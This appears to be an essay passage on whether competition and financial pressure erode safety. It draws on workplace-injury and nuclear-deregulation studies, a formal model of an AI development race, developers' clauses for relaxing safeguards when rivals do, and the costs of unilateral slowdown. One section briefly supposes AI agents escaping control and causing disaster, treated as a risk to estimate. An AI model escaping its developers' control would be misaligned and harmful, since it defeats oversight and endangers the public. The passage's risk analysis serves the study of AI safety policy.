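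Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, studied ordinary injuries at American workplaces from 2002 to 2009. When a firm's debt rose by a typical amount relative to its assets, injuries rose the following year by 5.6 percent of the average rate. Since firms with more debt may differ in other ways, they also studied three events that changed some firms' cash flow for reasons unrelated to safety: a 2004 tax holiday on profits brought home from abroad, the financial crisis, and large oil price swings. They estimate that a typical increase in cash flow would cut injuries by about 8 to 12 percent of the average rate.

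Firms with higher injury rates were also worth less, so the missing safety spending may have been a good investment that firms short of cash couldn't afford. Other evidence on debt is mixed. Cohn and Wardlaw cite a working paper that found more deaths at Chinese coal-mining companies with more debt. They also cite a small American study in which firms with more debt had fewer safety violations. Injuries also fell after the private equity buyouts described earlier, which usually add debt.

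Safety can also worsen when business is good. In *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022) found that American mines had substantially more injuries and broke more safety rules when world metal prices rose. Extra cash reduced injuries when it came without a rise in the value of producing more ore. Stopping to fix a machine costs more when each hour of production is worth more. AI developers are more like mines in a boom than airlines in a slump, so being able to raise money does not guarantee that they will take the time to be careful.

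None of these studies shows careful firms going out of business. Pagell, Parkinson and colleagues (2020) looked for this directly in *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival*, using records of more than 100,000 organisations in Oregon, and found that those with safe workplaces had significantly lower odds of surviving. A business that changed owners but kept operating counted as a survivor, according to Fisher College of Business' *Worker safety negatively relates to organizational survival, study finds*, so takeovers don't explain the result. Other differences between safe and unsafe organisations might. If the market doesn't reward employers for preventing injuries, which happen often enough to count, it seems unlikely to reward them for preventing an explosion that probably would never have happened anyway.

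### When nuclear plants had to compete

The best evidence against the view that competition reduces safety comes from American nuclear power. From the late 1990s, about half of the country's reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to companies that sold electricity in competitive markets. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared these reactors with those that stayed with the utilities, before and after the sales, and found that safety improved at the reactors that were sold.

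Unplanned power changes, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' exposure to radiation all fell at the reactors that changed hands, though the estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. The reactors also produced more electricity. Hausman thinks this is because a nuclear plant is cheap to run once built, so every day of shutdown is expensive. A reactor that makes $25 on each of the 24,000 megawatt-hours it produces a day loses $600,000 for every day it is closed, or $18 million in a month. A regulated utility that could pass its costs on to customers had less reason to worry about shutdowns.

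Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in this kind of research and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they excluded 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a reply the same year. Even the smaller estimate does not suggest that competition made the plants less safe by this measure.

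Hausman's explanation also depends on a regulator that can close an unsafe plant. Without one, the owner might save money by keeping a faulty reactor running. Hausman warns that an owner about to close a plant for good might also skip repairs, and that nobody can measure the risk of a meltdown directly. The improvement could therefore reflect better control of faults that interrupt production, with no change in the chance of a disaster.

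### A model of an AI race

The best-known model of competition between AI developers is *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, first published in 2013. In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI will not cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest score when its safety level is subtracted from its capability.

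After a disaster, every team gets 0. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and the losers get 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much a team minds someone else winning. Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and one leads by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can overtake it by choosing just under s − Δ. If it stays behind instead, it can expect (1 − e)s. Overtaking is better for it whenever s is above Δ/e, so the most safety the leader can afford is

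s = Δ/e

or complete safety if Δ/e is more than 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is only 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 percent. With an enmity of 0.4, it is 50 percent. If enmity is 0.2 or less, the leader can be completely safe and still win.

More teams make a narrow lead more likely. This table shows the average chance of avoiding a disaster when enmity is 1 and each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1.

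| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 33% |
| 5 | 20% | 17% |

A race is more dangerous on average when competitors know how close their rivals are, because a leader who sees a rival close behind has to give up almost all its safety precautions to stay ahead. AI developers often have a rough idea of how close their rivals are, because they publish their models' test scores.

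The percentages follow from harsh assumptions and are not forecasts. The model has a single race with one winner, and safety never helps a team win. Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts (2020), in *To Regulate or Not*, let developers choose between safe and unsafe work over many rounds. When a developer could win quickly, those that ignored safety did better. But the result depended on how long the race lasted and how likely unsafe work was to cause a setback. In some conditions, each developer's interests matched society's. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argue that developers are more likely to cooperate on safety if they trust each other, share the gains and have less to lose when someone else cheats.

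AI developers release new models every few months, so one that falls behind may still catch up. However, Trout notes that industry leaders describe the pursuit of human-level AI as a contest that could decide humanity's future. If they believe the winner will keep its lead permanently, they may behave as if there were only one race, even if they are wrong.

### What safety is worth to one competitor

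Trout's argument that competition matters more than limited assets does not depend on the race having a single winner. OpenAI spent more than $5 billion on research and development (R&D) in 2024, roughly one and a half times its revenue. A race increases R&D spending, but the share that goes to safety depends on whether safety helps a company get ahead.

Competition sometimes pushes safety spending down. Chatbots that make up facts put customers off, so a company that solved the problem would gain a large advantage, but research on preventing a catastrophe that has never happened brings in few customers. Trout also cites a survey of machine-learning researchers in which 70 percent thought safety research should have a higher priority. Respondents who read a description of safety research that included biased decisions by AI were less likely to choose "much more" priority. Trout takes this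 as a sign that catastrophic risks in particular are neglected. The evidence is indirect because the survey measured researchers' opinions rather than companies' budgets.

Safety research also helps competitors. Suppose a new way of monitoring AI agents would cost $100 million to develop and would cut expected losses by $40 million at each of five developers. It is worth $200 million to the industry, but the developer that pays for it gains only $40 million if the others can copy it. A developer that had the whole market to itself would pay for it. Evidence from other industries is mixed. According to Trout, one study found that firms in industries with fewer competitors did more to control pollution, but later work contradicted it.

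AI developers also share a reputation. If an accident at one of the five cost each of them $50 billion in lost business, the company responsible would bear only a fifth of the industry's loss. American nuclear operators learned after Three Mile Island that they were "hostages of each other", and they set up the industry body described earlier, which once got a plant owner's chief executive fired by leaking damaging information to the regulator. But a shared reputation can encourage secrecy. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer and embarrassing facts began to come out, other plant owners pressed the two sides to settle.

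A rival's carelessness can make a company's own precautions less valuable. Kunreuther and Heal give the example of small neighbouring countries with nuclear reactors, where a meltdown in one would contaminate them all. Suppose an AI developer sees a 20 percent chance that someone else will cause a catastrophe that ruins everyone. Preventing its own catastrophe is then worth a fifth less to it, because one time in five it would be ruined anyway. At a chance of 1 in 1,000, the difference would be negligible. This gives developers a serious reason to take less care only if they think their rivals are very dangerous, and even then they should keep most of their precautions.

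Some of these problems would remain even if every developer cared only about the public good. If each developer has a 5 percent chance, independently of the others, of wrongly deciding that a dangerous system is safe to release, the chance that at least one releases it is 23 percent with five developers and 40 percent with ten. Trout thinks developers need a way to check each other's decisions, and that their existing industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, has a long way to go before it can do what the nuclear industry's body does.

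### Clauses about competitors

Some AI developers' safety frameworks allow them to relax their requirements in response to competitors. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it do so if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the decision publicly, and check that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also promised to remain more careful than the other developer. Anthropic's October 2024 framework contained a similar clause, reasoning that Anthropic would then add little to the risk.

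That reasoning works better for some dangers than for others. If a terrorist can already get help with a weapon from one unguarded model, a second unguarded model may add little danger. But if two companies each run AI agents with a 1-in-100 chance of escaping and causing a disaster, the second company nearly doubles the total chance, to almost 2 in 100.

The clauses also give the least careful developer a lot of influence. OpenAI could stay slightly more careful than a reckless company and still be much less careful than it is now. The public announcement would at least warn governments that the standard was falling. Without such a clause, a company under pressure might abandon its rules altogether or find a reason they did not apply.

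### Slowing down alone

A leading developer could also slow down without waiting for its rivals to do the same. How long it could do so before they caught up depends on how close behind they are.

Suppose the leading developer is ten days ahead of its nearest rival in building a model with dangerous capabilities, and it postpones its model by six weeks. If the rival keeps to its schedule, the first such model arrives only ten days later.

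By waiting six weeks on its own, the leader would give up its place at the front and barely delay the first dangerous model. But it could use the time to improve its safeguards, which could make its own model safer. If all the other developers waited six weeks too, the first dangerous model would arrive a full six weeks later. Kunreuther and Heal note that when a few important players start to protect themselves, the rest sometimes find it worthwhile to follow.

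### Can safety pay, and can restraint backfire?

Competition can reward safety that customers can see. Trout notes that when products are very similar, companies may even spend too much on visible safety features to win each other's customers. Ordinary users can notice when a chatbot makes things up, and reviewers publish comparisons. Businesses find it much harder to judge how an AI system will behave once they use it throughout their operations. No customer can tell from using a model for a year whether its chance of causing a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000.

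Regulators can make safety profitable in the way Hausman describes. A government that can take a model off the market gives the developer a reason to prevent even accidents that would mostly hurt other people, because the model earns nothing while it is unavailable. As with nuclear plants, the strength of this incentive depends on how well the regulator can recognise an unsafe model.

Employees may be a stronger influence, since skilled AI researchers are scarce and can easily change employers. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic the same month. A company with a good reputation for safety can attract such people, but its competitors then lose employees who would warn them about risks.

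A careful developer might also do harm by being too cautious. Suppose two developers have the same number of customers, and each one's risk of causing a disaster is proportional to how much people use its models. The careful developer has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster each year and the careless one has a 3-in-1,000 chance, for a total of about 4 in 1,000. The careful developer then adopts safeguards that halve its risk per customer but slow its models, and some of its customers switch to the careless developer.

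| Share of the careful developer's customers who switch | Total yearly chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| None | 3.5 in 1,000 |
| One in ten | 3.75 in 1,000 |
| One in five | 4 in 1,000 |
| All | 6 in 1,000 |

The safeguards reduce total risk if fewer than a fifth of the company's customers leave. The possibility of losing customers to more careless rivals is a real argument against a careful company shutting down on its own, but a weak one against safeguards that few customers would notice. The argument is also convenient for any company that wants to keep going, and every developer can make it by assuming its rivals are more careless. To check it, a company would need good estimates of how dangerous its rivals are and how many customers would switch, and its rivals' risk is at least as hard to estimate as its own.
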